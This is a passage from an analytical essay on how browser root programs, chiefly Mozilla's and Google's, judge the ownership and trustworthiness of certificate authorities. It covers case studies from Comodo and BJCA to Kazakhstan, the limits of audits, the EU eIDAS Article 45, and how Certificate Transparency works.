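The new section also covers the purchase of a CA as a going concern, meaning a business that keeps running. Under this section, the purchase "does not, by itself" indicate more risk if the CA's operations, governance and issuance practices do not change materially. Ben Wilson (2026) presented a draft of this rule in April in *MRSP 3.1*. His summary mentioned operations and practices but not governance, which the final text also names.

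Mozilla's earlier *CA:RootTransferPolicy* already noted that one company can buy another without changing who operates the root or where the keys are.

This is sensible for most sales. If an investment fund buys a CA and leaves the staff and equipment alone, the CA is probably about as reliable as before. But an intelligence service that bought a CA would also leave them alone, because it would want the CA to look unchanged. Matthew Hardeman described such a purchase in the DarkMatter discussion, with state money passing through intermediaries. Adding governance to the rule helps if the buyer openly replaces the directors, but not if it gives the existing ones private instructions.

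Mozilla can still object to such a buyer, because the rule only says that a purchase is not a sign of risk by itself. The greater weakness is that Mozilla may decide without consulting the public. University researchers, not Mozilla, discovered TrustCor's ties to a spyware company. If Mozilla sees nothing wrong with a buyer and holds no discussion, people who know something about the buyer may not hear of the sale in time to object. A CA whose owner has been hidden from the beginning also has no change of ownership to report.

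### Ties that Mozilla calls unacceptable

On January 31, 2023, two months after announcing the decision on TrustCor, Kathleen Wilson asked readers of Mozilla's policy list to comment on new guidance for judging CAs. She wrote in *DRAFT* (2023) that she hoped to make difficult decisions "more deterministic". She revised the text several times in February, and by March 1 she considered everything settled except an item about auditors.

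Mozilla's *CA/Root Inclusion Considerations* is the result. It advises Mozilla to refuse or remove a CA if there is "reasonable suspicion" that the CA has close ties, through ownership or operation, to a company that does any of the following:

- It distributes malware or spyware.
- It runs network surveillance that intercepts traffic or passes on private information, either without permission or in a way that endangers people's privacy or devices.
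- It spies on people or organizations to obtain private information for personal, economic, political or military advantage.

Some conduct is also unacceptable, such as lying about a problem, deliberately breaking Mozilla's policy, or repeating a kind of misissuance that the CA claimed to have fixed. A CA that cannot legally contract with an American company is also unacceptable, regardless of its conduct.

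Mozilla calls a second group of circumstances merely "concerning". One of them is not enough, but several together can lead to refusal or removal. The ones that bear on ownership are:

- The CA's address is a mail drop, or one it shares with many other companies.
- Its representatives are not fully open about who controls it.
- It has ties to the government of a country that scores below 50 on an index of internet freedom or of corruption, and it cannot show that it has safeguards against corruption.
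- It is associated with a government that makes people install a government root, or that has used the CA's certificates to intercept traffic.
- Its owner also owns or funds a maker of surveillance software.
- It uses a shell company, an acquisition or some other misdirection to hide a relationship.

The guidance also defines control as a person's or organization's power to direct a CA's management, staff, finances or plans, or to decide who gets most of the seats on its board. A voting stake also counts as control if local law treats a stake of that size as control, but a stake below 10 percent never counts.

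These rules are stricter about companies than about governments. Close ties to a spyware company are enough for removal, whereas ties to a government that intercepts its citizens' traffic are only one concern among several. For the people under surveillance, this distinction makes little sense. It may reflect the fact that Mozilla has long accepted government CAs and could hardly exclude every state that has an intelligence service. (If a CA knowingly issued certificates for interception, it would also break Mozilla's policy, which is unacceptable in itself.)

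The two lists also overlap. DarkMatter's owner controlled both the certificate business and the group that the press linked to hacking. Mozilla could treat this as unacceptable, because the two were closely tied through ownership, or as only concerning, because the owner also had a surveillance business. The guidance does not specify which applies, so it is less deterministic than Wilson hoped.

Participants in the discussion disagreed about how much surveillance to condemn. Filippo Valsorda argued that everyone has to trust a CA, so a CA cannot belong to anyone who monitors people, however good the cause. Kurt Seifried pointed out that ordinary security firms monitor their customers' networks and watch criminal forums. VeriSign had once bought a company that spied on criminals. Wilson narrowed the wording to cover private information collected without permission or in a harmful way. The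 narrower wording exempts most network security work but might still cover a firm that infiltrates criminal forums.

Another reader, Steve Keller, listed 20 CAs in Mozilla's root store that already met at least one of the draft's concerning criteria. He listed twelve because of their countries' scores and the other eight because their auditors had no other trusted CA as a client. Wilson answered that Mozilla would look more closely only at a CA that met several criteria. She also asked whether the country scores were useful. They are a crude measure because they describe a country's government but don't show whether a particular CA there takes orders from it.

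### What an audit can find

Audits are the most regular check on a CA. An auditor can confirm that the CA generated its key in front of witnesses, keeps it in protected equipment, controls who can use it, and follows its written procedures. The auditor can also check a sample of the certificates the CA has issued.

Mozilla illustrated the limits of sampling in its 2015 report on CNNIC. If a CA signs a single false certificate for a webmail service, a random sample of 3 percent of its certificates will miss it 97 times out of 100.

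A sample is more likely to include a false certificate if there are more of them. If there are *k* false certificates among a large number of genuine ones, the probability that a 3 percent sample contains at least one is about 1 − 0.97ᵏ. That is 26 percent for 10 false certificates, 50 percent for 23 and 95 percent for 100. Sampling is therefore likely to find a widespread fault but would probably miss a single forgery, which might be all that an intelligence service needs.

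Even these figures are optimistic. The auditor has to recognize the false certificate after drawing it, and DarkMatter's auditors overlooked a fault in every certificate Bonnell checked. The auditor also draws the sample from the CA's records, and so has no chance of drawing a false certificate that somebody has kept out of them. An intruder with control of DigiNotar's logs could have done this.

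Ordinary audit reports also reveal little about how the auditor reached a conclusion. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) gives this as the reason for requiring a detailed controls report from CAs that issue website certificates. The requirement applies to audit periods that begin on or after July 1, 2027. The auditor must describe the CA's systems and each control, how and when the control was tested, the results, and what was left out. The first reports to cover a full year can't appear before mid-2028.

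The public may not see these reports. A CA has to give Mozilla its latest one within 30 days of a request and may black out details that would endanger its security. Mozilla expects to read them only when it has a reason, such as an incident or a new application.

A detailed audit report could have helped root programs assess TrustCor, which claimed that an agreement kept its shareholders away from the CA. An auditor could have tested whether any shareholder had a password or key card for the signing systems, but not whether employees with access would obey a shareholder.

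Even a perfect audit of procedures offers limited protection against a CA's owner. Many safeguards require several employees to act together, which protects a CA against one corrupt employee but does much less against an owner, who can give orders to all of them or replace those who refuse. The CCADB's rules also restrict audit reports to whether the CA meets the stated criteria, so auditors can't use the report to raise concerns about the owner's connections.

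Audits also cover past conduct, whereas root programs need to judge what an owner will do later. An audit can expose a careless or impatient owner, but not one who behaves perfectly until he is ready to abuse his position. Suppose one CA owner in 100 plans to do this. He will pass every audit that an honest owner passes, so the chance that a given owner is dishonest is still one in 100 after any number of clean audits.

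### Weighing benefit against risk

Google's test, that value must exceed risk, can be written as an inequality. A root program should keep a CA only if

B > p × H

where B is the benefit that users would lose without the CA, p is the probability that the CA abuses its position, and H is the harm if it does. All three have to refer to the same period, such as a year. The same test can be put as a limit on the probability: p has to be smaller than B divided by H.

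Suppose, using invented figures, that a CA is worth $1 million a year to users and that one abuse would do $500 million of harm. A root program should then keep the CA only if the chance of abuse is below 1 in 500 a year.

| Assumed chance of abuse in a year | Expected harm | Decision if the benefit is $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | Keep |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500,000 | Keep |
| 1 in 100 | $5 million | Remove |

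The decision changes at a chance of abuse somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and nobody can tell these two probabilities apart for a particular CA. Past experience does not help much. Suppose 50 CAs, about as many as Mozilla trusts, had operated for 20 years without any abuse by an owner, and that any abuse would have come to light. If the true chance of abuse were 0.3 percent a year for each CA, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of a clean record over those 1,000 combined years. Even this hypothetical record could not quite rule out a risk above the limit of 0.2 percent. It would also describe an average CA, not one whose owner has a spyware business.

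The test is more useful when the benefit is very small. If a CA is worth only $10,000 a year to users, the chance of abuse has to be below 1 in 50,000, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could show this for any company. Mozilla could therefore refuse DarkMatter without estimating how likely it was to forge certificates.

The test has the strange implication that a very large CA should stay even if abuse is certain. If users would lose $1 billion without the CA, its benefit exceeds the $500 million harm from abuse. Root programs can avoid this result by removing CAs in ways that cause users much smaller losses, as Mozilla did with its cutoff dates for CNNIC and TrustCor.

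Google can measure a CA's benefit fairly well by counting certificates and connections. It also has evidence about risk when the problem is poor management. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), which announced that Chrome would stop trusting the CAs Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock by default, cited both the test and Google's expectation that CAs improve after incidents. A CA's past incidents are on record and are some guide to its future ones, but there is no such record of an owner's intentions.

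Mozilla is still as inconsistent about weighing a CA's benefits as it was in DarkMatter's case. Its policy mentions only risks, but Mozilla also reviews Value Statements, and its guidance recommends a "risk versus value assessment" before removing a CA over several concerning circumstances. The policy's reference to "typical users" is also a poor fit for surveillance, because an intelligence service may want to intercept the mail of a few dissidents, which the typical Firefox user would never notice. Mozilla did not read the phrase that narrowly when it refused DarkMatter.

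### Who has to prove what

Nobody can measure the probability of abuse, so much depends on who has the burden of proof. In 2010 Mozilla put it on CNNIC's critics by asking them for a false certificate that CNNIC had issued, and the critics lost. Under the 2023 guidance, "reasonable suspicion" of close ties to a spyware company is enough to put the burden on the CA, which loses if it cannot dispel the suspicion.

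Several changes to the draft moved the burden further toward the CA. Wilson had first listed CAs whose representatives were "evasive" about ownership. Seifried suggested "not fully transparent" instead, to require CAs to be honest rather than require Mozilla to catch them lying. He also suggested covering any CA that "appears to have" lied, since Mozilla cannot know a CA's intent. Wilson adopted both changes.

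The comparison with a loan guarantee, which Wilson adopted in DarkMatter's case, is a good reason to put the burden on an applicant. It is a weaker reason when many websites already use the CA, because removing it also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Mozilla's guidance only partly reflects this difference, because it recommends weighing risk against value before removing an existing CA over concerning circumstances, but not over unacceptable ties.

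A CA cannot prove that nobody secretly controls it. Suspicion is also easy to create, and a competitor or a hostile government might spread it on purpose. A fair rule would therefore require a CA to prove only what an honest company can prove, such as who owns its shares, who appoints its directors and where its money comes from. TrustCor did not meet this standard, so nobody had to decide whether it was spying.

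Mozilla considered asking for some of this in advance. In February 2023 Wilson, at someone's suggestion, proposed treating a CA's failure to publish independently audited accounts as a concern. Hardeman thought the cost might outweigh the benefit. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert guessed that most CAs in Mozilla's root store would not meet the requirement, and feared that under it only small subsidiaries of very large organizations could be CAs.

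Dennis Jackson replied that EU companies already have to publish a balance sheet, and that all but small ones need a full audit. He attached the accounts of LuxTrust, a CA in Luxembourg, and mentioned that the Tor Project, a non-profit with a turnover of about $8 million, publishes audited accounts too. He asked why CAs should not meet the standard that applies to small charities.

Jackson had the better argument on cost, although accounts alone do not always reveal the ultimate owner. Mozilla left the item out of its guidance, but its policy requires CAs to answer its surveys accurately. Google gives CAs 14 days to answer its requests for information. Either company could use these powers to ask every CA who its beneficial owners are, without waiting for a scandal.

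## Are operators with similar ties treated alike, and who can overrule the decision?

Root programs have not always treated operators with similar ties alike. The clearest example is Comodo, a large CA that browsers continued to trust while its majority owner also controlled NSO Group, the maker of the Pegasus spyware. Other unequal outcomes are easier to justify because the evidence was weak or a suspect company never held the signing keys. Outsiders have little power to overrule a root program. The main exception is a 2024 European Union law that requires browsers to recognize certain certificates from providers that European governments supervise.

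### Comodo and the owner of NSO Group

On October 31, 2017, the American private equity firm Francisco Partners (2017) announced that it had bought a majority stake in Comodo's CA business, later renamed Sectigo. Böck (2017) pointed out in *Comodo gets controversial new owner* that Francisco Partners also owned 70 percent of NSO Group. A year earlier, the research group Citizen Lab had revealed that somebody had used NSO's Pegasus spyware to attack the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, the Emirati activist whose wife's phone Project Raven later broke into.

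Francisco Partners bought a majority stake in NSO in 2014, for $120 million according to CyberScoop's *NSO Group founders buy back their spyware company*. *Francisco Partners Offloads Israeli Surveillance Company NSO* (Wenkert, 2019) reported that NSO's founders and managers bought the company back in February 2019. For more than 15 months, Francisco Partners therefore controlled both a spyware maker and a CA that could sign certificates for any website.

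NSO said it sold its technology lawfully to governments fighting terrorism and organized crime. But CyberScoop also cited Amnesty International research finding that governments had used Pegasus on journalists, anti-corruption groups and dissidents.

In *MITM company acquires MITM tools*, Gutmann (2017) wrote that Francisco Partners also had stakes in SonicWall and Procera, which make equipment that inspects network traffic, and a former stake in Blue Coat, whose products repressive governments had used against their citizens. The chairman of Comodo's CA said that the CA had no direct connection with SonicWall, according to Kerner (2017) in *Francisco Partners Acquires Comodo’s Certificate Authority Business*.

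Comodo's tie to a spyware maker was better established than DarkMatter's, because DarkMatter denied the press reports about its hacking, while nobody disputed that Francisco Partners owned NSO. In Comodo's favor, Francisco Partners invested in companies to sell them later, and NSO sold a tool to governments, while DarkMatter reportedly ran the hacking operation itself. Comodo's CA was also a valuable business that a single forged certificate could have ruined, so Matthew Hardeman's argument that an owner's greed protects a CA is much more convincing for Comodo than for DarkMatter, which had few customers.

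These differences could justify keeping Comodo only if someone had first examined the relationship between the two companies, which Mozilla had the power to do. In the same months, Mozilla engineer Gervase Markham wrote about Symantec's sale of its certificate business to the CA DigiCert that "trust is not automatically transferable between organizations" (quoted in Dark Reading's *Will New Ownership Open New Opportunities for Digital Cert Vendors?*).

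When Francisco Partners sold Sectigo in 2020 to another American investment firm, GI Partners, Mozilla held a three-week public discussion. Ben Wilson (2020) opened the discussion with *Sectigo to Be Acquired by GI Partners*, saying he believed the sale complied with Mozilla's policy. Wayne Thayer asked whether Sectigo would change its practice statement. Ryan Sleevi asked about equipment and layoffs, because Sectigo had said its separation from Comodo left it with fewer than half the employees it needed. Tim Callan of Sectigo expected "no meaningful changes", and dropped "meaningful" after Matt Palmer objected that Sectigo might interpret it generously.

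Nobody in that discussion asked who had invested in GI Partners or what other companies it owned. A year earlier, DigitalTrust had named Sectigo in its appeal as a CA whose complicated ownership Mozilla had never questioned. Two years after the discussion, when Mozilla had specific allegations about TrustCor, it asked directly about shared owners and officers, past and present. Because Mozilla asks about owners once there is a scandal, a CA with well-known but unexamined owners has an advantage over one that happens to be in the news.

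A CA in Comodo's position would have a serious problem under the guidance on ownership ties that Mozilla adopted in 2023. Mozilla has not had to apply that guidance to a CA as large as Sectigo.

### Blue Coat and the keys it did not hold

In May 2016 people noticed that Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, had issued an intermediate certificate in the name of Blue Coat, an American maker of equipment that can intercept encrypted traffic. In *Revoke/Untrust BlueCoat SSL certificates*, a user called primexx asked Mozilla to revoke the certificate, saying it would let Blue Coat intercept anything it wanted. If Blue Coat had held the certificate's key, its devices could have intercepted traffic on computers that nobody had set up to trust them, as the MCS firewall in Egypt did.

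Symantec answered that it had held the private key at all times. Rick Andrews of Symantec said Blue Coat could only request certificates, and Symantec's normal checks limited these to domains Blue Coat had been shown to control. The intermediate also could not sign further intermediates. But the certificate contained no limit on domains. Andrews said Symantec did not usually add such limits because they would cause problems when a customer legitimately acquired a new domain.

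If Symantec's account was true, Blue Coat had a managed subordinate CA, the same arrangement that Mozilla later offered DarkMatter and TrustCor. Mozilla treated the three companies alike in this respect, since a company with a worrying business could have its name on an intermediate as long as somebody else controlled the key. Phillip Hallam-Baker argued in *Should we block Blue Coat's 'test' intermediate CA?* (2016) that limits on domains are a failsafe and matter little if the customer doesn't have the key. He was right about the customer, but a limit in the certificate would also have protected users if Symantec's checks had failed.

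Nick Lamb worried about the outcry because, he wrote, if people attack a CA for every disclosure, CAs have good reason to disclose nothing. Symantec had created the intermediate about nine months earlier, and the public learned of it only because Symantec disclosed it that May. Lamb thought a forgotten Disney intermediate, which nobody had protested about, had been a greater risk. It had no limit on domains either, and it had issued a certificate for wm-flor-ap689wdwdisneycom, a name that cannot exist on the public internet because it is missing its dots.

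Lamb also accused Symantec of claiming that an audit covered the intermediate, although Symantec had created it after the audited period. Peter Bowen replied that yearly audits cover a CA's controls, including those for creating intermediates, and that the next report would cover the new intermediate. Even with a special audit, an intermediate could operate for about five months before anyone read a report on it, because the minimum audited period was 60 days and Bowen allowed another 90 for the auditor's work.

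Symantec's best defense weakened in June 2016, when it agreed to buy Blue Coat for $4.65 billion. Eric Mill, who had defended the intermediate, asked whether Blue Coat could still be said not to possess the key if Symantec owned both Blue Coat and the CA. Sanjay Modi of Symantec promised to keep the CA separate from Blue Coat's products, with policies to prevent anyone from using it to inspect traffic. Symantec would publish the policies once they were settled. In 2019, DarkMatter similarly promised to keep two businesses with one owner separate, but Mozilla did not accept the promise.

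Kathleen Wilson closed the request to revoke the intermediate because she believed that removing some old Symantec roots from Firefox had already resolved it. She did not say there whether a maker of interception equipment should have an intermediate.

### Beijing Certificate Authority

Beijing Certificate Authority (BJCA) applied to Mozilla in 2020. In 2021 the security company Recorded Future reported on One Pass, a BJCA program that gives people in China access to information about their state benefits. A client had requested the review after employees installed the program. The report, *“Beijing One Pass” Employee Benefits Software Exhibits Spyware Characteristics*, called BJCA a state-owned enterprise and concluded that One Pass had traits of spyware.

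BJCA had suspicious ties to the Chinese state and had made software, One Pass, that may have contained spyware. Public discussion of its application began on November 30, 2022, the day Mozilla announced its decision on TrustCor (Ben Wilson, 2022, *Public Discussion of BJCA's CA Inclusion Request*). After six weeks Mozilla still had questions, and Wilson opened another three weeks of discussion about how BJCA separated its domestic and international businesses and whether One Pass contained spyware (Ben Wilson, 2023, *Public Discussion re*).

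BJCA said its Chinese and international systems used different equipment because Chinese rules did not accept the key-protection hardware that international rules required, and no product satisfied both. It said the systems were in separate locked cabinets in the same secure room, and that opening a cabinet involved at least four people. BJCA denied that officials had access to its servers or data. It said it knew of no Chinese law that could affect the security of its international system, and promised to tell the browser makers if a conflict arose that it could not resolve.

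Before BJCA replied, Kurt Seifried had pointed out that people who run technical safeguards can get around them if they are told to, and that an employer can replace those who refuse. All four people at the cabinet worked for BJCA, whose chief executive also headed the committee that supervised both systems. BJCA said that its board and the disclosure rules for listed companies would constrain him. They might constrain him if he acted on his own, but they would not stop a secret order from the state.

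BJCA wrote in its *Response to CA root inclusion considerations* that One Pass was security software for digital certificates, not spyware, and that BJCA did not intend to use it to collect users' private information. BJCA gave Mozilla a link to the current version, 3.8.1. Seifried wanted the older version that Recorded Future had described, and argued that BJCA had to prove itself trustworthy. Ben Wilson was skeptical of the accusation because every report he could find repeated the same source.

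On March 13, Kathleen Wilson asked the critics whether they had observed One Pass damaging a computer or gaining unauthorized access. They had not. The next day she announced that she had found no reasonable suspicion that it was malware. Mark Steward, a volunteer, then examined Recorded Future's report and called it "a whole lot of nothing." In his reading, it relied on automated tests by two outside services, although Recorded Future had written that it verified the findings independently. He also thought most of what it described was ordinary for a program that installs other software. For instance, the report treated a recently updated Windows file as a sign that somebody had adapted the program, but the file showed only that the test machine had the latest updates. Steward stressed that he was not declaring One Pass safe. Wilson thanked him and approved BJCA on March 16.

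The evidence justifies treating BJCA differently from TrustCor. Researchers had found TrustCor's spyware in an app, and TrustCor admitted it was there. The accusations against BJCA relied on one report, which was weak when read carefully. BJCA also answered Mozilla's questions without contradicting itself.

Yet Mozilla did not apply the stricter burden of proof it was adding to its guidance in those same weeks. That guidance allowed BJCA's ties to the Chinese state to count as a concern, because China has one of the worst records on internet freedom. One Pass also installed two of BJCA's domestic root certificates on people's computers. But Kathleen Wilson asked the critics only about malware in her final question, much as Johnathan Nightingale had asked CNNIC's critics for a false certificate in 2010.

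Mozilla could have taken the milder option of limiting BJCA to certain top-level domains, such as .cn. Before the final decision, someone at Mozilla raised this possibility in BJCA's application, *Add BJCA root certificate(s)*, and asked why BJCA did not want it. BJCA replied that its customers in government, medicine and finance used addresses with many endings, including .com and .org, and that Chinese registrars sold domains with at least 70 different endings. Mozilla approved both roots for websites and email without a limit, and they went into Firefox 114. This was fair to BJCA's customers, but it left everyone else with the full risk if the Chinese state ever gives BJCA an order it cannot refuse.

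### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's government asked Mozilla to include its national root certificate in 2015. Mozilla later said it had refused after learning that the government meant to use the certificate to intercept people's traffic. In July 2019, Kazakh internet providers told their customers to install a government root themselves. Researchers at the University of Michigan then measured interception of connections to 37 domains, including addresses of Google, Facebook and Twitter.

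No browser trusted the Kazakh root by default, but browsers normally accept any root that the user installs, because companies and schools need this for their own networks. In August 2019 Google, Mozilla and Apple made an exception and blocked the root even for people who had installed it. They blocked another in December 2020, when the government tried again.

Kazakhstan is the easiest of these cases to decide. The government had announced a plan to make people install the certificate and later intercepted traffic with such a certificate, so the program did not have to infer from the operator's connections what it might do. It is also the only case here in which outsiders captured false certificates in use. They could because the interception targeted ordinary users of popular sites and the government did not hide it.

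### How many trusted authorities belong to governments?

The number of government CAs depends on what qualifies as one. In 2022, Purushothaman and colleagues found that government roots made up about 14 percent of Microsoft's root store, 7 percent of Apple's and 6 percent of Mozilla's. These are percentages of certificates, and one government can have several. They also exclude many companies in which a state owns shares. D-Trust belongs to the German federal printing company and SwissSign to the Swiss post office, though both look like ordinary commercial CAs.

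Mozilla has continued to admit such CAs. According to Mozilla's *CA/Closed Root Inclusion Requests*, roots from Hongkong Post and SHECA, a CA in Shanghai, reached Firefox in the first half of 2019, while Mozilla was deciding about DarkMatter. In mid-2024, Mozilla's *CA/Dashboard* included pending applications for national roots from Thailand, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and Bangladesh.

The programs justify keeping government CAs by treating them like any other applicant. A CA that follows the rules and passes its audits can stay, whoever owns it. Kathleen Wilson approved BJCA because it had shown that it complied with all of Mozilla's rules. This approach means Mozilla does not have to rank governments, and a small country's CA can serve local people who prefer it. But Mozilla kept CNNIC in Firefox in 2010 by the same reasoning, and the committee in DarkMatter's case later called audits, in Rescorla's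 words, "a floor, not a ceiling".

Root programs place some extra limits on governments. These include Microsoft's limits on domains and Mozilla's rule for what it calls "super CAs", which sign certificates for many subordinate CAs that run their own operations, as national systems often do. Each subordinate must apply and be accepted before Mozilla will proceed with the root. In 2024 Mozilla's dashboard listed six such applications on hold, two from Brazil and one each from South Korea, Taiwan, Venezuela and India. The rule prevents a state from bringing in many unexamined operators under one root, but it does not limit the state's own power to sign certificates.

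### What explains the unequal outcomes?

The table puts the cases next to each other, including the two from earlier years of this dispute that Mozilla decided against the CA.

| Operator | Worrying tie | Position before the dispute | Outcome at Mozilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkMatter (2019) | Owner controlled a group reported to hack for the UAE | Trusted through another CA | Refused and blocked |
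| TrustCor (2022) | Shared officers and investors with a spyware maker | Trusted | Phased out |
| Comodo's CA (2017) | Owner also controlled NSO Group | Trusted, very large | Stayed |
| Blue Coat (2016) | Made interception equipment | Had its name on an intermediate, but Symantec held the key | Request to revoke closed |
| BJCA (2023) | State-owned, with software accused of being spyware | New applicant | Admitted |
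| Kazakhstan (2015) | The government planned interception | New applicant | Refused |

The strength of the evidence explains much of the difference in how operators are treated. It explains quite well why Kazakhstan and TrustCor were treated differently from BJCA, but it does not explain the treatment of Comodo, whose owner openly held a majority stake in a spyware company.

Candor matters too. *Review of e-Tugra's Inclusion in Mozilla’s Root Store*, a 2023 discussion of a Turkish CA after a security failure, lists what Mozilla looks for after an incident: that the CA takes responsibility, acts urgently, finds the cause, and answers anyone's questions quickly and in detail. BJCA did this, but TrustCor did not. However, candor is a better guide to how a CA handles mistakes than to whom it serves, because an intelligence service could easily hire someone to answer questions politely and on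 time.

Newcomers do not always fare worse than incumbents, since Mozilla admitted BJCA, a newcomer, and removed TrustCor, an incumbent. Mozilla also did not exclude CAs simply for being Chinese or state-owned. The UAE could still complain that an American investor with a stake in spyware received less scrutiny than an Emirati one. There are too few cases to tell whether nationality, size or chance explains the difference.

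Comodo's size is the most plausible remaining explanation for its treatment. Removing a CA with a large share of the web's certificates would have broken many sites, and the expected benefit would have been hard to show. This reasoning is not arbitrary, since the harm to users is real. However, it would mean that an intelligence service could best protect itself from removal by buying a large CA, where a false certificate would also look most ordinary.

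### Do size and state ownership protect a careless authority?

Recent removals suggest that even an established CA with government customers can lose browsers' trust if it keeps breaking the rules. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, an established American CA whose customers included banks and governments. Google cited years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Mozilla followed about a month later. Entrust had been seeking to add more roots to Firefox, and Mozilla's dashboard still gave that request its top priority. By January 2025 Entrust had agreed to hand its public certificate business to Sectigo, and participants in the discussion *Sectigo acquires Entrust business* were asking who would maintain the systems that customers used.

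Chunghwa Telecom is Taiwan's largest telephone company, and the government owns about a third of it. In 2025 Google announced that Chrome would no longer trust new Chunghwa certificates by default, again because of poor compliance and too little improvement. Taiwan is a democracy on good terms with the United States, so Google probably wasn't motivated by hostility to the country.

Symantec is a harder test because it was far larger than either. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* records that Symantec issued improper test certificates between 2009 and 2015. Symantec also let outside organizations without the required audits issue certificates of the most strictly checked kind, and did not tell Mozilla when it discovered this. Google and Mozilla stopped trusting Symantec's old roots, but only after a long transition in which DigiCert bought the business. According to Dark Reading, DigiCert promised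 to replace all the affected certificates for free and without disruption.

Symantec's size therefore gave it more time and made the transition easier for its customers. But all three removals were based on errors that anyone could look up, so we can't tell from them whether a program would remove a very large CA with a clean record because of who owned it.

### Who checks the root programs?

At Mozilla, two people usually decide on an application. During the BJCA discussion, Seifried asked whether everything rested on Kathleen Wilson. She replied that Ben Wilson took an application through the process and either denied it or recommended approval, and that she then made the final decision, consulting colleagues at Mozilla if she found it difficult. She said they had chosen to divide the work this way, and that for long periods in the previous 15 years she had done both jobs alone.

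A CA that loses can appeal within Mozilla, but the committee that hears appeals defers heavily to the original decision, as DigitalTrust found. Other root programs are a partial check, since each makes its own decision, but they do little to help a rejected CA. A website needs a certificate that all its visitors' browsers accept, so refusal by Chrome alone makes a certificate nearly useless to it. The strictest large program therefore decides which CAs can stay in business. Removal by other programs also doesn't protect users whose own browser still trusts a bad CA.

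All four major programs belong to American organizations. Under Kathleen Wilson's 2023 draft of Mozilla's guidance, a CA was unacceptable if it could not contract with a company based in the United States. A participant, John Han, asked whether this let the American government control which CAs were on Mozilla's list. American sanctions could keep a foreign CA out by making such a contract illegal, even if the CA had never issued a bad certificate, but the rule doesn't give the government a way to force Mozilla to accept a CA.

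Other governments can reasonably complain about this dependence, but giving each of them a veto over removals would be bad for users, who would then have to trust any CA that any one government protected.

### Article 45 of the EU's eIDAS regulation

The European Union has tried to shift some of this power. Its 2014 regulation on electronic identification, eIDAS, created "qualified" website certificates (QWACs), which state the legal identity of the person or company behind a site. Only providers with qualified status may issue them, and a supervisory body in each member state grants that status and can withdraw it. For years browser makers gave these certificates no special treatment.

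The revised regulation of 2024 changed Article 45 in three ways:

- Browsers must recognize qualified certificates and show the identity information in them in a user-friendly way. Small companies are exempt during their first five years of providing browsers.
- Nobody may impose mandatory requirements on these certificates beyond the regulation's own.
- Under the new Article 45a, a browser maker may take precautions against particular certificates only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. It has to notify the Commission, the supervisory body and the provider. If the supervisory body investigates and leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

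In November 2023, while legislators were still considering the text, more than 500 scientists signed an open letter against it, and Mozilla and other technology organizations published their own objections. They feared that any member state could give qualified status to a CA it controlled, and that browsers would then have to accept that CA's certificates for encrypted connections throughout the EU. The government could use those certificates to intercept traffic far outside its borders. The critics also thought the ban on further requirements might stop browsers from insisting on safeguards such as Certificate Transparency.

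Critics read Article 45a as requiring browser makers to find a problem with specific certificates before they act, a return to the position Nightingale took in 2010. Suspicion about an owner would not be enough. Mozilla could not have removed TrustCor under such a rule, because nobody ever found a bad TrustCor certificate.

The Commission replied that the critics had misread the obligation. In a statement on the law's adoption, it said that browsers had to support qualified certificates only so that they could display a website owner's identity. In its view, Article 45 did not restrict how browsers set up encrypted connections or check the keys used for them, and browser makers could keep applying their own security criteria. Legislators had also added a recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the law, stating that the obligation does not affect browser makers' freedom to secure web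 traffic with the technology they consider most appropriate.

At least one technical design fits the Commission's reading. A website can use two certificates. An ordinary one, from a CA the browser maker has chosen, secures the connection, and a qualified one only identifies the site's owner to visitors. A dishonest issuer of qualified certificates could then make a site appear to belong to somebody else, but it could not decrypt anyone's traffic.

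If the Commission is right, the law lets root programs keep control of the decision that matters for interception. The recital makes the Commission's reading plausible, but the articles refer to recognition without limiting it to display, and a Commission statement does not bind the EU's Court of Justice. The regulation has been in force since May 20, 2024.

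## What limits the harm if a trusted authority serves someone else?

If a root program misjudges who controls a CA, several technical measures can still limit the damage. The most important is Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs where anyone can look up the certificates that CAs have issued. CT makes it very hard for a disloyal CA to use a false certificate against people with up-to-date browsers without leaving public evidence. It gives much less protection to people using other software that doesn't check whether certificates are logged, and to websites whose owners don't check the logs.

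### How Certificate Transparency works

The break-in at DigiNotar in 2011 prompted the development of CT, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), a report by a large internet infrastructure company. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, describes the usual procedure:

1. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain and signs a precertificate. This has the same contents as the planned certificate, but browsers do not accept it.
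2. The CA submits the precertificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to publish the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours.
3. The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate and signs it.
4. When a browser receives the certificate, it checks that the SCTs come from logs it recognizes.
5. Monitors, which are programs that read every new log entry, look for their customers' domains and alert the owners. The owner has to decide whether a certificate is genuine, because a stranger cannot tell who ordered it.

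Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two SCTs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for a longer one. Either way, the SCTs must come from at least two log operators.

A log can add entries but cannot secretly remove them. It computes a short digest of each entry, then repeatedly combines the digests in pairs until one value is left, which it signs. Changing any entry would change that value. The log can prove that it contains a particular certificate by supplying one digest for each level of pairing, or about 30 for a billion entries.

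Browsers do not ask for this proof, partly because the request would tell the log's operator which site the user was visiting. They only verify that at least two operators have promised to publish the certificate. In *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, Keeler (2025) compared these promises, called SCTs, to counter-signatures and conceded that the system as deployed gives relatively weak security for such a complicated design.

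Chrome began requiring logging in 2015, but only for extended-validation certificates. Since version 68, released in July 2018, Chrome has required it for every certificate issued after April 2018, and Apple has required it for new certificates since October 15, 2018 (Korzhitskii and Carlsson, 2020, *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs*).

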